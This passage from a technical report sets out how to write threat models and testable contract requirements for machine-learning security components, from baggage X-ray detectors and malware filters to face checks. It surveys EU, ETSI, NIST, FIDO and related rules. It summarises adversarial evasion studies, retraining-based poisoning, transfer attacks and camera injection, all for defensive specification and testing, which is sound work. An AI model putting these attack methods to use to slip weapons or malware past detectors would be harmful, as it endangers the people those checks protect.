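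| Anything at all | A thief holding objects up to a stolen phone that unlocks by face |

A smuggler needs the bag to hold a weapon and, if an officer looks at the image, to pass for a bag some passenger might carry. The smuggler chooses what to pack, and the officer has no original to compare it with, so the smuggler is not limited to making small changes to a randomly chosen bag.

The pixel limit is also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change. For malware, an attacker who can add a thousand harmless instructions has no reason to add only ten. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on the number of altered features matters less than whether the program still works and survives preprocessing.

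The limit also permits changes that no attacker could make. An X-ray image depends mainly on the material and thickness of the bag's contents, so Liu and colleagues could not use the faint colour patterns that mislead models trained on photographs. NIST describes the same difficulty in network security, where two research groups found that attacks designed for images produced data that could not occur in real traffic. Current work on baggage has moved towards physical objects. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) proposes a new X-ray detector and lists "realistic perturbations" and differences between scanners among the conditions that a detector must withstand.

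Small-change tests still have some use. They need few resources and are easy to repeat, and a model that fails them is unlikely to resist an attacker who can make the same changes and larger ones. But passing them supports a security claim only if the threat model describes an attacker confined to small changes, for instance because someone compares the altered image with the original.

### What the attacker can spend

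The attack budget is the effort that the specifier assumes the attacker can make. The Common Criteria already has a scale for this, called attack potential. Evaluators score an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment it requires, and the total determines the grade.

The factors carry over to learned models better than the grades do. The time required, for example, can differ greatly between the first attack and later ones. Finding the first evasion may take a team months, while producing the next takes minutes, as with the Android apps. The smartcard version of the method scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, and a threat model for a learned component should do the same. The expertise an attack requires is less stable than it is for hardware, because one specialist can package the attack as a program that others run without understanding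 it.

Knowledge of the target separates attackers less sharply than it does for a smartcard, because a transfer attack can work without any secret information. The attacker benefits from a good substitute model, which depends on public data and published research as much as on leaks from the vendor. Opportunity covers the number of queries and attempts, but a grade reduces these to a few points, so a tester who reads "moderate opportunity" can't tell whether to send 100 files or 100,000. Equipment is the easiest factor to carry over. For a spam filter it may be a laptop, and for a baggage detector the main item is an X-ray scanner.

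The scale has no natural place for the share of training data that the attacker can influence or for the attack's success rate. A flaw in a conventional product can often be exploited reliably once found, whereas a physical object that misleads a detector in one position may fail when the bag tips over. Kawamoto and colleagues observed in 2023 that the Common Criteria and other established security standards had not addressed threats specific to machine learning. A sensible compromise is to use the five factors as headings and list quantities under them, including the number of queries, the number of attempts and the share of training data. The grade can be included for readers who know the scheme, but it cannot replace these figures.

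The budget should also state what happens to an attacker whose attempt fails. A fraudster whose false video fails an online face check can try again under another name, but a passenger caught with a gun will probably be arrested.

### Exclusions, and help from NIST and ATLAS

No component can resist every attacker, so the last step is to record what is out of scope. A useful entry names the excluded attack, the reason for excluding it, any control that covers it, and the event that would require reconsidering the exclusion. For example, "The attacker does not have the model file" is a reasonable assumption until the vendor publishes the file, sells the product to the public or loses a laptop that contains it. If an attack is excluded only because it currently seems too difficult, the entry needs a review date.

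NIST's taxonomy helps make the list complete. It links each type of attack to the goals it serves and the capabilities it requires, so once an author has settled what the attacker can reach, they can see which attacks remain possible. NIST does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. It also does not specify how many queries a fraudster will pay for or how many months a smuggling ring will wait, so the system's owner has to supply those figures.

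ATLAS adds evidence about individual techniques. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, and introduced a maturity field. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity and that MITRE updates it monthly, so the catalogue is a convenient prompt for reviewing what the threat model excludes.

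A maturity label describes the technique, not the reader's product. A technique that attackers have used against a chatbot may not work against a baggage scanner, while one labelled only as feasible may work well. Much of the recent expansion of ATLAS covers language models and agents, so it is less useful to the owner of an X-ray detector. A threat's absence from ATLAS is also a weak reason to exclude it from the threat model. Foundjem and colleagues reported several threats that ATLAS did not cover, although they used a language model to extract threats from the literature, and ATLAS has grown since.

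### A baggage scanner and two smugglers

Suppose an airport uses a model to mark suspicious items in X-ray images of bags. An officer glances at every image and opens the bag if the model has marked something or the image looks odd. The table describes two attackers. The budgets are illustrative, and an airport would need advice from police and customs to set its own.

| Element | Opportunist smuggler | Organised group with its own scanner |
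|---|---|---|
| Rule to break | No passenger takes a gun or knife to the gate | The same |
| Goal | Get one knife through, once | Find a method that works for many bags |
| Knowledge | Has a rough idea of what X-ray images look like | Has read the research and has public X-ray images; lacks the vendor's parameters |
| Access to inputs and sensor | Packs one bag; cannot touch the scanner | Packs many bags; can scan them privately beforehand |
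| Queries | None beyond seeing whether an officer opens the bag | Unlimited on a substitute model; few on the real system |
| Training data | One bag, if the airport retrains on its own images | Every bag its couriers send through |
| Constraints | The knife must be usable and the image must look ordinary | The same; the method must also survive handling and a different scanner |
| Budget | An evening and household items | Six months, three specialists, a second-hand scanner |
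| Attempts | One or two | Thousands in private, ten at the checkpoint |
| Cost of failure | Loss of the knife, possible arrest | Loss of a courier, and a warning to the airport |
| Excluded, and why | Attacks designed against the model; this attacker lacks the means | Bribed officers, whom staff vetting covers; owning the vendor's detection software, while the vendor controls sales |

The two columns lead to different tests. The opportunist mainly hides the knife among other things, so the airport needs test images of awkwardly packed bags. *STING-BEE* (2025), a baggage-screening research project, offers scans in which threat items lie in unusual positions to hide them better. A detector that does well only on tidy bags will fail against this smuggler even if nobody attacks the model itself.

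Evidence about the organised group comes mostly from Liu and colleagues. In their physical experiment, they designed objects using one model, packed them in real bags, scanned the bags on a commercial machine, and gave the images to detectors they had trained separately. DOAM scored as follows on 80 of these images.

| Position of the objects | DOAM's score |
|---|---|
| No objects in the bag | 91% |
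| Best position found | 33% |
| Slightly moved or turned from there | 51% |
| Random position | 76% |

A second detector, of a general type called Faster R-CNN, showed much the same pattern, falling from 95% to 25% with the best placement and to 76% with random placement. The attack therefore carried over to detectors not used to design it. It was much weaker when the objects moved, which supports the table's entry on handling, since bags tip and slide on their way to the scanner.

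The researchers used a commercial scanner with their own detectors, because the vendor's detection software is a trade secret. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes a successful attack on a commercial inspection system. Mean average precision counts wrong labels and false detections as well as misses, so a score of 33% does not mean that two-thirds of the knives got through. The study is good evidence that the organised group belongs in the threat model, but it does not reliably show how often the group would succeed at a particular airport.

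Rehearsing on a scanner is also less reliable if it is a different make from the airport's. *CRaFT-XDet* reviews research showing that detectors lose much of their accuracy on images that differ from their training data, such as those from a different scanner. The airport's detector has the same problem if it was trained on images taken elsewhere. The threat model should state whether the group has the same make of scanner as the airport, and testers should use the airport's own scanner.

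### Common errors

Many threat models describe an attack on the classifier and leave out the rest of the system. Gilmer and colleagues discuss an experiment in which printed spectacle frames made a face-recognition model mistake the wearer for someone else. At a door with a guard, they argue, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard. Testing only the spectacles could overstate the danger, because the guard might notice that the wearer is not the person the model identified, or understate it, because the disguise might work better. Leaving out the rest of the system also hides possible remedies. Kawamoto and colleagues note that controls outside the model, such as restricting who can submit inputs, can reduce the damage from the model's errors.

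Another error is to assume that the attacker tries once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in fifty attempts. The attempts have to differ, because resubmitting an identical file to an unchanged model gives the same result, but an attacker can usually vary them. The number of attempts can be large. NIST cites the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state benefits agencies in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. A check that stopped 99.9% of that many attempts would still let about 80 through.

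Authors also tend to treat the model as fixed, although its owner will retrain it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order of moves matters. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a better model. The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker can study the new model and adapt. The threat model should therefore state how quickly the defender responds and whether the attacker can see the retrained model.

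Retraining also gives the attacker a way to manipulate the detector. Suppose the airport retrains its detector every three months and uses the bags that officers did not open as examples of harmless luggage. A knife that got through then enters the training data labelled "harmless", and the organised group can add more such examples by sending more bags. The group's entry in the threat model therefore needs a figure for how many bags it could send between retrainings.

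## What laws and standards require

The main laws and standards on AI and product security do not give figures for how much resistance to manipulation is enough. They leave that decision to the developer or operator, although some name the attacks that a model has to withstand. The rule with the clearest wording does not directly apply to most security products.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must deal with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The list does not include prompt injection by name,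 though an instruction hidden in a file is arguably an input designed to make the model err.

The Act does not define "appropriate". Under Article 9, the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. The provider chooses both, and for most high-risk uses it also assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider follows recognised standards. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the buyer can expect.

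These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, Article 15 will not directly cover ordinary malware filters, spam filters, payment-fraud detectors, face verification or baggage scanners. The reasons vary by system in the text that the EU adopted in 2024.

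Annex III has no entry for malware or spam filters. It does include safety components of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55 excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", such as a filter that protects a power station's network. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding, so this exclusion has a weaker legal basis than those in the annex.

The annex's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The entry on biometrics covers remote identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that someone is who they claim to be. A bank's face check is therefore not high-risk, although fraudsters have reason to attack it.

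Baggage scanners come under a separate regulation on aviation security, and most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply to them directly. Instead, Article 102 requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for approving security equipment that uses AI. Those rules may eventually hold scanners to requirements similar to those in Article 15.

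The exclusions make some sense because the Act aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a misfiled email rarely causes such harm. The Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute reproduces this definition in a comparison of the Act with its own standards (ETSI, 2025). A vendor that constantly retrains its malware filter could therefore plan for routine retraining from the start, which weakens the argument that repeated assessments would delay protection.

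The gap matters most to companies that buy a malware filter or a face check, because Article 13 gives them no right to learn what level of resistance to manipulation the vendor tested. They have to ask for this in the contract.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers many products that Article 15 does not. It places duties on manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU, and lighter ones on importers and distributors. The Act takes full effect in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

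The Act divides "important" products into two classes. Class I includes anti-malware software and identity-management products such as biometric readers. A manufacturer can assess a Class I product itself if it fully applies a harmonised standard or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor. Firewalls and intrusion-detection systems are in Class II, which generally requires outside assessment.

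A European standards body writes a harmonised standard in response to a specific EU request. The EU must also cite the standard in its Official Journal, as ETSI explains. If a manufacturer then complies with it, the product is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

ETSI released final drafts for 17 product categories on 13 August 2026, including antivirus software and firewalls but not biometric readers. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that comment periods end between mid-September and mid-November, and that the final versions should appear by December 2026. According to its own text, the anti-malware draft is "one voluntary means of conforming" to the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), so Poireault's statement that vendors "will have to meet" the standards is too strong. But a vendor that ignores the standard may have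 to pay for an outside assessment, so many will probably follow it.

That draft, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), has 52 numbered requirements in its main part. Eleven concern authentication and access control, and nine concern security updates. No heading mentions machine learning, evasion or detection rates, although the threat list includes "advanced threat actor techniques", which is broad enough to cover attacks on a model. Most of the headings concern protecting the product itself from attackers who want to disable or corrupt it. These protections matter because a filter is useless if an attacker can switch it off, but they do not make the model better at recognising disguised malware.

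An annex extends the requirements to remote data processing, including the authenticity and availability of communication between the installed product and the vendor's servers. This matters for a filter that sends doubtful files to the vendor for a second check, because an attacker may cut the connection.

The draft for intrusion detection is harder to rely on. An April version, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026), states that readers should expect substantial changes before publication.

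The Act may still cover evasion through its requirement that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A method of disguising malware so that a filter passes it arguably fits this definition, and there is a precedent, since the copying of Proofpoint's model received a CVE number. Read literally, however, the requirement would keep every malware filter off the market, because every vendor knows that its model misses some files. The Act does not distinguish a single missed file from a repeatable method that defeats the filter, though a sensible reading would.

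### ETSI's standard for AI systems

For wording specific to learned models, a specifier has to turn to a voluntary standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. National adoption does not make it law, but a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. Because it is not a harmonised standard, compliance creates no presumption that a system meets the AI Act.

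The standard sets out 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. It assigns duties to developers, system operators (who deploy or maintain a system) and data custodians (who control the data). It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which matters when a vendor claims to comply.

Provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to requiring resistance to manipulation. It requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks" and cope with unexpected inputs and failures. The standard defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers evasion, and it treats data poisoning as one type. But the provision does not specify an attacker, an attack budget or an acceptable success rate, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same malware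 filter complies.

Taken literally, the provision requires immunity, which no model can offer. Provision 5.1.3-4 states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, operators may weigh the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls, so in practice each organisation sets its own level of protection. In the announcement of the standard by ETSI (2026), the chair of the ETSI committee said that the work allows organisations to place "full confidence" in secure and resilient AI systems, which is a stronger claim than the text of the standard supports.

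Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks. It only recommends that the threat modelling address attacks specific to AI, and its examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive details about the training data from the model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training set. Evasion, the main threat to most security functions, is not among the examples. The list is open, so a careful author will add evasion, but someone who uses the examples as a checklist could produce a threat model for a baggage scanner that omits disguised knives. Indirect prompt injection appears in the introduction but not in any provision.

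When developers identify a threat that they cannot resolve, provision 5.1.3-2 requires them to inform the system operators, who must in turn inform end-users. This is one of the most useful provisions for a buyer, because a vendor that knows its filter fails on a certain kind of disguised file has to disclose the weakness, and the buyer can then add another control. Informing end-users is awkward for a security function because they may include attackers. For example, the people who use a bank's face check include fraudsters trying to defeat it. Because the provision recommends detailed descriptions of the risks, the bank would need to decide how to warn honest customers without helping fraudsters exploit the weakness.

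Provision 5.2.2-2 requires developers who offer outsiders an API, through which other software can query a model, to apply controls against attacks made through it. The standard gives limits on the access rate as an example but does not suggest a number. Such limits do little against transfer attacks or attackers who have an offline copy of the product. Provision 5.2.5-4 recommends but does not require that developers check whether outputs allow users to reverse engineer non-public aspects of a model. That check might have caught the scores in Proofpoint's message headers.

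The standard requires developers to ensure that the models and systems they release have been security tested, and operators to test again before deployment with the developers' support. It does not specify which attacks to try or what counts as a pass. Under provision 5.2.5-2.1, both parties "should use independent security testers" with relevant technical skills. This is only a recommendation, so a vendor can comply with only in-house testing. The standard also recommends, but does not require, new security tests after a major update (5.4.1-2), and it does not define "major". A malware filter that its vendor retrains every week could therefore come to differ greatly from the version that passed.

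Some less-noticed provisions are relevant to attacks already on record. Developers, operators and data custodians must check and clean data and inputs, and must do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback (5.2.1-4.1). This applies directly to false "not spam" reports like those Gmail received. Where human oversight serves as a control, developers or operators must design and verify technical measures to support it (5.1.4-3). An airport that relies on an officer to catch what the scanner misses would need to show that the officer can do so.

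The standard includes systems with deep neural networks, but it does not state whether it also covers simpler ones, such as a naive Bayes spam filter. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. A contract can settle this by naming the component.

### Companion documents

A separate specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess whether a system conforms to EN 304 223. The trade association techUK reported in January 2026 that the specification was still in development (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*), and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, assessors have the standard's provisions and an implementation guide, TR 104 128, but no agreed procedure for deciding whether a system passes.

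Another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, gives a method for checking systems that change, which Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes. An organisation collects the requirements that apply to its system, identifies the risks of not meeting them, and derives metrics and thresholds. Software then gathers evidence such as logs and test results and compares it with the thresholds. A check can run on a schedule or start after an event such as a model update or a drop in performance. The organisation can review the results itself or give outside auditors access.

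This would help with the malware filter that is retrained weekly, since each retraining could trigger a new check. But the organisation sets the thresholds from its own analysis, and if they are lenient, the filter will keep passing. Automated monitoring also can't count unnoticed evasions, so the evidence has to include tests with deliberate attacks.

### UK guidance

EN 304 223 grew out of the voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025), the government justified the code by citing risks that distinguish AI from other software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. DSIT submitted the code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard and promised to update its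 own version to match, but had not listed an update by May 2026. A new contract should therefore cite EN 304 223 with its version number, because "the UK code" may later refer to a different text.

*Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is guidance for designers. It describes itself as neither a comprehensive assurance framework nor a checklist, and warns that complete security against adversaries can never be assured. It therefore gives vendors no basis for claiming to be "NCSC compliant".

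Its questions are still useful for a specifier. They include what would happen to the wider system if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would find out, given that the model can't be relied on to report its own errors. It suggests fixed rules outside the model to limit the damage. It also says that a model adapted from a publicly known parent is particularly exposed to transfer attacks, because an attacker can build a substitute from the same parent. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor which parent model it used and keep the answer confidential.

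### NIST and ISO guidance

US federal agencies choose security controls for their systems from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The predictive AI overlay is the closest match for a fraud detector or malware filter. An overlay specifies which controls an organisation should put in place, such as access restrictions or monitoring, but does not set the share of attacks that a model must detect.

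NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the protection of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. A learned malware filter falls under the first two, since it is an AI system that needs protection and is also used for defence. The profile helps organisations set priorities, but it is voluntary for private companies and sets no pass mark.

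ISO/IEC 27090, still in draft in 2025, is international guidance meant to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate security threats to AI systems, including poisoning and evasion. Because it sets no requirements, a buyer learns little from a vendor's claim to have followed it unless the vendor also shows what steps it took.

### Evolv and liability for claims

A company can face legal action over a security product that uses machine learning even where no AI law applies. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Evolv Technologies. Evolv sold walk-through security scanners to schools and other venues. The FTC alleged that the company deceptively advertised that AI enabled the scanners to find weapons while ignoring harmless personal items.

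The complaint described a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Staff then increased the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to about 50%. Every detection threshold involves a trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms, but a customer who believed the advertising would not have expected it.

The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about matters such as weapons detection, false alarms and speed compared with metal detectors. It also required the company to let certain school customers cancel their contracts. It did not impose a fine or set a minimum detection rate.

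The FTC's case against Evolv concerned ordinary misses and what the company had promised. The FTC did not allege that anyone had manipulated the model, so the case does not establish a duty to resist attacks. It does suggest that vendors need evidence before they advertise a scanner as hard to fool. It also gives vendors a reason to promise less, and a buyer who wants an enforceable level of resistance still has to write it into the contract.

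### The rules compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | Attacks named | Measurable level | Who must test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems; most security functions fall outside | Data and model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks | None; the provider sets thresholds | Provider; some biometric systems also need an outside assessor | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
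| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of products sold in the EU | No attacks on models in its essential requirements | No detection rate | Manufacturer; generally an outside assessor for Class II and some Class I products | Full effect in December 2027; final ETSI product standards expected by December 2026 |
| EN 304 223 | Nobody by law; the parties to a contract that cites it | Adversarial inputs, poisoning, model inversion, membership inference; prompt injection in the introduction only | None | Developer and operator; independent testers recommended | Adopted December 2025; conformance specification apparently unpublished |
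| UK code of practice | Nobody; voluntary | Poisoning and indirect prompt injection, among others | None | Developer and operator, on a voluntary basis | Published January 2025; update to match ETSI promised |
| NCSC principles | Nobody; guidance | A range of attacks, including transfer attacks | None | Nobody | First published August 2022 |
| NIST AI overlays | Federal agencies, where they adopt them; voluntary for others | Depends on the overlay | Controls, but no detection rate | The organisation that applies the controls | Proposed August 2025 |
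| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody; voluntary | Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI | None | Nobody | Preliminary draft published December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nobody; guidance | Threats specific to AI, including poisoning and evasion | None | Nobody | In draft in 2025 |
| US consumer protection law, as in the Evolv case | Companies that advertise to US customers | None | Whatever the company claims | The company needs evidence for its claims | In force; Evolv case settled |

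## How to write requirements that can be tested

EN 304 223 does not quantify the resistance to attack that it requires, so the contract writer must do so. A requirement is testable if two competent laboratories, working separately, would normally agree on whether a product meets it. To make a requirement testable, the writer must state the function protected, the attack class, the attack budget, the measure, the threshold, the confidence level, the behaviour on failure and the events that require a retest.

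### The eight parts

Suppose a company's contract for an email gateway states that "the malware filter shall withstand adversarial attacks". The vendor could claim to comply after blocking one disguised file, and the company could claim a breach after one got through. The reworded requirement below, which uses illustrative figures, would settle most such disputes.

| Part | Repaired requirement |
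|---|---|
| Function protected | The gateway keeps malicious attachments out of staff mailboxes |
| Attack class | Evasion: testers alter known malicious files, which must still work afterwards |
| Attack budget | For each file: one working day, published tools and 500 submissions; testers see verdicts but not scores or parameters |
| Measure | Share of the original files for which testers get a working version delivered |
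| Threshold | Below 10% |
| Confidence level | 90% |
| Behaviour on failure | If there is no verdict within two minutes, the gateway holds the attachment and alerts staff. After a confirmed miss, the vendor blocks the file for all customers within four hours |
| Retest | A short automated test after each retraining; the full test every six months and after any change to the type of model or the threshold |

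The requirement applies to the gateway as a whole, so a disguised file counts as stopped if the model misses it but a fixed rule catches it. That suits a buyer, who cares about what reaches the mailboxes. A developer who wants to know how the model performs alone needs a separate requirement for the model.

Whether a filter passes a test can depend on how testers count failures. If they submit 500 versions of one malicious file and only the last gets through, the failure rate is 0.2% by version but 100% by original file. The second figure is more useful because a criminal needs only one version that works.

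The confidence level is necessary because the threshold applies to the filter's true failure rate, while testers see only a sample. If testers could beat a filter on 20% of files, they would still fail with all ten files in a ten-file test about 11% of the time. The confidence level limits this risk and determines how many files the testers have to try.

The retest rule has two levels because nobody can repeat weeks of expert testing for a filter that the vendor retrains every week. The short test replays evasions that testers have already found, so it can show that a retrained model has become vulnerable to them, but it can't reveal new ones.

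### A limit on false alarms

A gateway that held every attachment would pass this evasion test. Every resistance requirement therefore needs a second requirement that limits false alarms, such as "at the same threshold, the gateway shall hold no more than one in 5,000 harmless attachments from the company's own mail". A company that receives 100,000 harmless attachments a day would have up to about 20 a day to release by hand.

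Both limits must apply at the same threshold. Otherwise, the vendor can use a strict setting for the evasion test and a lenient one for the false-alarm test. A public comment submitted to NIST (2020) likewise argued that in biometrics (automatic recognition of people by features such as their faces), a limit on accepted fakes means nothing without a limit on rejected genuine users. It proposed 0.1% for accepted fakes and 5% for rejected genuine users as reasonable limits.

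NIST reported results this way in its 2023 evaluation of software that detects fake faces. It gave the share of missed fakes when false alarms were at 1%, and the share of false alarms when missed fakes were at 1%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. A buyer can then compare two products without guessing how strictly each vendor set its threshold.

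FaceTec, which sells face verification, urged NIST to require that systems accept no fakes at all. A vendor can meet that requirement by rejecting everyone, and no finite test can prove that the rate of accepted fakes is zero.

### How biometric tests count successful fakes

Biometrics has gone furthest in expressing resistance to attack as a number, partly because a laboratory can make masks and printed photographs to a recipe, show them to a sensor and count how many it accepts. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing against presentation attacks, defines the error rates for these tests.

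The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one type that the fake-detection software classifies as real people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people that it classifies as fakes. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes that the whole system accepts, which means they pass the fake-detection software and also match the victim. If the software lets through 10% of printed photographs and half of those match the victim's reference picture, the IAPAR is 5%. Older documents use the name IAPMR.

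A bank should usually set its limit on IAPAR, because it counts the event that costs the bank money. APCER is more useful to a developer looking for the weak part of a product. The standard's 2023 edition also introduced RIAPAR, which combines accepted fakes with rejected genuine users (Biometric Update, *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*). ID R&D, which sells fake-detection software, welcomes RIAPAR as an incentive to test at a threshold that is both secure and convenient. But a buyer still needs the two separate figures, because products with the same RIAPAR may differ in how many fakes they accept and how many genuine users they reject.

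Results are most useful when the laboratory reports them separately for each type of fake, meaning all fakes made by the same method. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets login standards, prescribes 14 types with 150 presentations each, or 2,100 in all. A face check that accepted every paper mask and no other fake would accept 150 of the 2,100, or 7.1% on average. It would pass a 15% limit on the average, although anyone with a paper mask of a customer could get in. The average also depends on which types the laboratory includes. Adding ten types of printed photograph, all rejected, would lower it to 4.2%, but the face check would still accept every paper mask.

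### Current thresholds

FIDO has two certification programmes. One covers biometric components of login devices, such as a phone's fingerprint reader, and has four grades called BioLevels. The other covers remote face verification, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set separate rules for proving an identity when opening an account and for logging in later. NIST wrote them for US federal services, but a private company can adopt them in a contract.

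| Scheme | Fakes accepted (IAPAR) | Genuine users rejected | Impostors accepted without a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | At most 15% for each type | 7% (level 1), 5% (level 1+) | 1% or 0.01%, depending on level |
| FIDO component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | At most 7% for each type | 7% (level 2), 5% (level 2+) | 1% or 0.01%, depending on level |
| FIDO face verification, Level 1 | At most 7% for each type, 4% overall | 7% | 1% |
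| FIDO face verification, Level 2 | At most 7% for each type, 4% overall | 7% with a photographed document, 5% with an electronic picture | 1 in 3,000 |
| NIST, remote identity proofing | Below 7% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| NIST, logging in | Below 7% (recommended) | Below 5% (recommended) | 1 in 10,000 |

The rate in the last column covers only impostors who show their own face or finger. Both FIDO and NIST warn that it does not account for someone who actively tries to impersonate the user, so a vendor's claim of "one error in 10,000" does not cover attacks with masks.

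Naming a certificate is also less precise than stating the figures. For BioLevel 1+, FIDO's table of requirements limits the acceptance of impostors who don't use a fake to 0.01%, but the text gives 1%. For BioLevel 2, the table gives 1% and the text 0.01%. A contract that requires "FIDO BioLevel 2" should therefore state which figure it means. FIDO and NIST figures for genuine users are not directly comparable, because FIDO counts whole transactions, which may include several tries, while NIST counts single comparisons.

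FIDO applies confidence intervals to some error rates but not to others. For the rates of rejecting genuine users and of accepting impostors who don't use a fake, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must fall below the limit. For fakes, FIDO allows 10 acceptances in 150 at the 7% level and 22 in 150 at the 15% level, so a product whose true rate is somewhat above 7% can pass by luck. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit to avoid failing by chance. That is plausible, but a buyer can check whether a vendor has done so only by looking at the results.

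The test laboratory iBeta is stricter. Its *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) describes a Level 2 test in which no more than 1% of attacks may succeed. The laboratory may spend up to $300 on materials for each of five types of fake, which typically include silicone, latex or resin masks. This is a good example of an attack budget that a buyer can understand.

Proposed and actual limits on the share of fakes accepted range from zero (FaceTec) to 15% (FIDO), with the commenter's 0.1% and iBeta's 1% in between. NIST proposed 15% in the draft for logins that FaceTec quoted, then settled on 7%. Some of this variation reflects different fakes, since 1% against cheap printouts may be easier to achieve than 7% against good masks. None of the figures is calculated from how much fraud an organisation can tolerate, so a bank has to work out its own.

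### Camera injection

Tests with masks and screens do not cover camera injection, because the false video never passes in front of the lens. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* called injection the biometrics industry's main fear in 2026. It also quoted Allgrove, a specialist at the test laboratory Ingenium, as saying that detection of presentation attacks, such as masks and screens, is fairly mature. Ingenium stands to gain from demand for injection tests, but if the assessment is right, the most developed thresholds cover the attack that worries the industry less.

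FIDO only requires the vendor to document its protections against injection and the laboratory to verify that documentation. Nobody has to attempt an attack, though FIDO says later versions may add penetration testing.

NIST's rules for logging in recommend that the service check the integrity of the sensor and the device, for instance through information the device has signed. If the comparison happens on a central server, the service must authenticate the sensor or device before it captures the picture. NIST also lists controls against injection attacks and forged media among the changes in the new edition. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, has since released matching criteria that include injection attack detection (Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*).

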